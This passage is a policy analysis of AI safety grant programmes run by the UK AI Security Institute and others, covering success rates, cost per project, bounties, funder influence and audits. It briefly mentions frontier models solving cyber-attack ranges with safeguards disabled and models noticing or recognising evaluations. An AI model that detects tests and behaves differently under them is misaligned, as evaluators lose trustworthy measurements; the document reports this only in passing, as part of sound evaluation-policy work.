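| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% | Up to £200,000 |
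| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% | About £450,000, if AISI awarded the full £27 million |
| AI Safety Fund | Over 100 | 11 | Under 11% | Over $450,000 (about £340,000) |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | 9 | 3% | About $420 |

Applicants to AISI's two schemes had similar odds overall, but the Alignment Project rejected more of them early. About 27% of applicants to the systemic safety scheme reached the shortlist, and about a quarter of those won funding. The Alignment Project shortlisted fewer than 13% but funded almost 60% of its shortlist. Rejecting people early wastes less of their time, provided the first form is short and somebody reads it properly.

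Applicants can waste a lot of time. If each first proposal for a systemic grant took five working days and each shortlisted team spent another five on the second stage, applicants spent about 1,900 working days, or almost nine years of one person's work, competing for 20 one-year grants.

Low odds probably hurt newcomers most. A reviewer with half an hour per proposal may rely on the applicant's track record, and a small non-profit can't write ten proposals in the hope of winning one. AISI could test this by publishing separate success rates for newcomers. For example, if newcomers had sent 200 of the 300 systemic applications and won five of the 20 grants, their success rate would have been 2.5%, compared with 15% for everyone else.

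Oxford leads three of the 20 systemic projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, counting the first organisation that the AI Security Institute lists for each project as its lead. The other 13 projects each have a different lead, so 16 organisations lead the 20 projects. Oxford, Edinburgh and King's lead three of the five projects that mainly test AI systems.

The awards aren't very concentrated. Two of the 20 projects picked at random would have less than a 3% chance of sharing a lead organisation. The number of applications from each university also matters. If Oxford sent 45 of the 300 applications, its three wins would match the average success rate. A university's fame also doesn't show whether its researchers are new to evaluation.

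### Whether the work would have happened anyway

The Challenge Fund asked applicants for research that wouldn't otherwise happen, but an applicant's word is weak evidence of this. A better method is to track what unsuccessful shortlisted applicants do next. There were 62 on the systemic shortlist and 41 on the Alignment Project's.

Suppose that after two years, 45 of the 60 Alignment Project winners have completed the research they proposed, and 16 of the 41 runners-up have done so with money from elsewhere. The completion rates are 75% and 39%, so the grants appear to account for about 22 of the winners' 45 completed projects. If the scheme spent £27 million, each additional project cost over £1.2 million, compared with an average grant of £450,000.

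Even that would probably overstate the scheme's effect, because a competent panel picks the projects most likely to succeed. A lottery like the one AISI considered for the systemic shortlist would avoid this problem, but it's unclear whether AISI held it.

There is little evidence so far on whether the schemes bring in new evaluators. The first Oxford paper to credit a systemic grant came out before AISI announced the winners, so at least some of that work was already under way. LawZero won an Alignment Project grant in February 2026, and Canada's government promised it C$150 million seven months later. LawZero's project might well have gone ahead without the grant, though more slowly.

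The case is better for the money that OpenAI added to the Alignment Project. AISI already had reviewed proposals waiting, so the extra money probably paid for projects that AISI would otherwise have rejected, though some of those teams might have found another funder.

### What £200,000 buys

The AI Security Institute could spend £200,000 on one full-sized systemic grant or on bounty tasks. It offered £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, plus £2,000 for computing once it had accepted the design.

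| Way of spending £200,000 | Cost of each | Number bought | Paid development time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One research grant | £200,000 | 1 project | About 3,200 hours, if two people work for a year at £100,000 each including overheads |
| The smallest bounty tasks | £5,000 | 40 tasks | 600–1,200 hours |
| The largest bounty tasks | £17,000 | 11 tasks | 825–1,650 hours |

The bounty buys many more separate pieces of work, but the grant may buy at least twice as many hours, because the bounty's rate of £100 to £200 an hour has to compensate builders for the risk of earning nothing.

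The figures in the table hold only if every builder succeeds. If half of them fail after receiving their £2,000, each successful task costs £2,000 more, and the same budget buys 28 small tasks or 10 large ones.

It also leaves out the time AISI's staff spend on the bounty. To get 28 finished tasks when half the builders fail, AISI must accept 56 designs. If it accepts one design in five, it must read 280. At two hours for each rejected design and ten for each accepted one, including feedback and the final check, this takes about 1,000 hours, or more than seven months for one person. An institute short of engineers might reasonably prefer to award one grant.

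A bounty task and a grant-funded research project are also hard to compare. Oxford's grant contributed to two benchmarks and two other papers, though other funders paid for some of that work. Anyone can read those papers, whereas AISI planned to keep the bounty tasks private.

The bounty's main advantage for bringing in new evaluators is the number of people it can reach. But AISI hasn't published the number of builders, and 40 small tasks could come from 40 different people or from five experienced contractors who each built eight.

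### The AI Safety Fund as a yardstick

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organisations that together received more than $5 million.

Judging by their titles, seven of the 11 projects are mainly evaluations. They include Nemesys Insights' benchmark for industrial control systems, Morgan State University's comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI, and SecureBio's tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. If the grants were of equal size, about $3.2 million (£2.4 million) went to evaluations. On the same assumption, five of the 20 systemic grants went to evaluations, for a total of about £1 million.

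Part of the reason is that the AI Safety Fund asked for evaluations. Its requests for proposals listed "AI Agent Evaluation" as a topic, while AISI's guidance for the systemic grants excluded work on the models themselves.

In May 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* described the money in its full title as funding for AI safety testing, but only about £1 million of it went to tests. The programme's leader, Christopher Summerfield, gave a better standard when it was announced, telling people to expect "a huge body of ideas" for adapting society to AI, according to Computer Weekly. By that standard, a good study of how courts should use AI agents counts as a success even if it contains no test.

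The AI Safety Fund looks less effective at finding new evaluators. Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio already specialised in AI safety or biological threats. FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights all belong to the group that won the European Commission's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Only four of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees are universities, whereas 17 of the 20 systemic projects include one. A specialist can start work quickly, but a second funder that hires the same specialist doesn't add to the number of people who can build a test.

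### Whether anyone uses the tests

The best evidence that a test is being used is another organisation running it on a new model and publishing the scores, or changing a decision because of them. Neither of Oxford's benchmarks has a confirmed case of this.

The clearest example of AISI funding something that outsiders use is Inspect Evals, its public collection of tests, which was not funded through any of its four schemes. AISI paid for the collection's development and maintenance, while Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of volunteer groups, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). The maintainers wrote on Manifund, a website where projects raise money, that AISI, its American counterpart and METR all use the collection. They were asking for funding, so they had an incentive to overstate its importance, but a false claim about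 three well-known organisations would be easy to expose.

According to the maintainers, people use the tests to measure how much a better agent scaffold improves a model, and adapt the tests to study whether models notice they are being evaluated. Without the collection, people would often have to rely on abandoned research code.

Volunteering on Inspect Evals is probably also a good way into the field. A newcomer can take a published benchmark, rewrite it for Inspect, and have the maintainers check it. This teaches the engineering but gives less practice at the harder job of deciding what to measure. A funder could combine both kinds of practice by paying grant winners to add their benchmarks to the collection. At the bounty's rates, £10,000 of a £200,000 grant would pay for 50 to 100 hours of this work.

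### Whether the tests arrive in time

A test of dangerous capabilities can be out of date before its builders finish it. AISI's cyber tests show how quickly this can happen.

The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber tests are "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack over many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower.

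A month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks was also close to its limit. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the model completed all six every time, as reported in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

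AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a specialist security company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer". The result shows that AISI needs an even harder test, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user could do, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

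All this took less than eight months. A team that won a 12-month grant in April 2026 to build a cyber range would still have had four months left when the models solved Zero Energy.

The table uses two AISI estimates of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. AISI estimated eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The time for each funding scheme runs from when applications opened to the end of the work. The Alignment Project figure assumes a one-year project that began when AISI announced the winners.

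| Work | Time taken | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation bounty | 4.3 months | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Building Zero Energy | 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| A 12-month grant, without the application | 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | About 18 months | Almost 5 times | About 14 times |
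| Alignment Project | About 19 months | 5 times | 16 times |

Someone who designs a two-hour task for today's best model, then spends 18 months winning a grant and building the task, may therefore need one of about 28 hours by the end. These figures are rough, because AISI warns that its trend isn't a forecast, and both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend predicted.

The bounty was much faster than the grants, which is a strong argument for using bounties to buy capability tests. But Zero Energy took about as long as the bounty and was still beaten on the first attempt, so builders also have to make tests that are well beyond what current models can do.

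One way to do this is to build a large set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty. The security company Irregular did this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. That left 140 unsolved challenges for testing later models. A grant recipient could release the easier tasks after three months and spend the rest of the year on the harder ones.

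A test that the best models have beaten can still be useful for evaluating other models. The AI Security Institute used its cyber tasks and ranges to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed ones. It found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. This matters because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. But the gap used to be six to ten months, so old tests now stay useful for less extra time.

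The timing objection is also much weaker for tests that don't measure raw ability. A more capable model won't necessarily be less biased towards particular online services or better at ignoring a fake notice on a web page. Researchers can rerun such tests for years if someone maintains the code, although models may eventually learn to recognise the examples.

### Complaints about the rules

Some of the schemes arguably excluded the people most likely to be new. Independent researchers couldn't lead a systemic project, and companies couldn't apply to the Challenge Fund. It is reasonable for a funder awarding £200,000 to require an accountable organisation that can employ staff, keep accounts and return misspent money, but less so for a £5,000 test. AISI did let individuals enter the bounty, and it opened the Alignment Project to companies and independent teams. But both are now closed, and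 AISI expects its next programmes to be "academic", which could leave many potential newcomers with fewer options than they had in 2024.

The AI Security Institute has a better answer to complaints about payment, because it switched the Challenge Fund to monthly payments about three months after launching it. Payment is still in arrears, which favours organisations with savings. Advancing small non-profits two months' costs as standard would largely solve this, though the Institute could lose some money if a project collapsed.

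### Complaints about the funder

AISI sets the priorities for its schemes and has a large part in choosing the winners, including the final say on the systemic grants. A good argument for this is that AISI knows which tests it lacks and which ones models have already beaten. But researchers who want its funding have a reason to study the risks it already takes seriously.

Those risks can also change for political reasons. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that AISI exists by ministerial decision, not by law, and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The change to a security focus left bias and discrimination outside its scope. Someone who had spent 2024 learning to test models for bias would have found AISI a less promising funder a year later. Rost rates AISI's accountability as "adequate" but its legitimacy as "strained". These are one researcher's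 judgements of AISI as an overseer of AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it awards grants.

A funder could reduce the problem by reserving part of each budget for proposals outside its priorities and letting an independent panel choose them. A 10% reserve from a £5 million budget would pay for ten grants of £50,000.

Company funding raises a different concern, because a researcher hoping for another grant might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a funder's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help fund the Alignment Project, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's partners. AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

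The reply is that the money pays for projects that would otherwise go unfunded, and that a public body runs the competition. OpenAI has stated that its grant did not influence which projects AISI chose. The AI Safety Fund is more open to this criticism. The independent Meridian Institute managed it at first, but the Frontier Model Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's founding members are the four AI companies that helped pay for the fund.

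There is no public evidence that a company influenced a decision in either scheme. AISI could make such influence easier to check for by publishing who funded each project and any limits on what the researchers could publish. Readers could then see whether teams with company money ever report serious faults in that company's models.

Secrecy about winners is the hardest criticism to answer. AISI published the names of the systemic and Alignment Project winners, and the Frontier Model Forum published all 11 of its grantees. The UK government promised to announce the Challenge Fund's winners too, but there is no public list. DSIT edited the official notice on 27 October 2025, almost three months after the fund closed, and it still lists no winners. Some projects may be too sensitive to describe, and AISI has a good reason to keep test questions private, but neither justifies hiding how many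 grants it made or how much it spent.

### Audits and parliamentary scrutiny

There is no known audit or independent review of these schemes. One may exist in records that are hard to search, but Parliament and the auditors seem to have looked mainly at the larger bodies around AISI.

The National Audit Office (2025), which audits British government spending, published an overview of DSIT for 2024–25. UKRI alone spent £10.02 billion that year. The £4 million for the systemic grants is about 0.04% of that, so it's unsurprising if national auditors focus on other spending. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, held a hearing on UKRI in June 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The witnesses included Sir David Grant, who had led an independent review of UKRI in 2022, before any of AISI's schemes existed.

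In February 2026 a Member of Parliament also asked ministers whether the government's risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate. The junior technology minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) by describing AISI's work with the national security community and AI companies. An MP could use a similar written question to ask how many Challenge Fund grants AISI made, how many bounty tests it bought, and how many of the recipients had never worked on AI safety before.

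Planning the evaluation would be easier before the next scheme opens. Applicants could state on the first form whether they had built a safety test before, and agree to answer a short survey two years later, whether or not they won. A £5 million fund could set aside 1%, or £50,000, for an outside researcher to follow winners and unsuccessful applicants.
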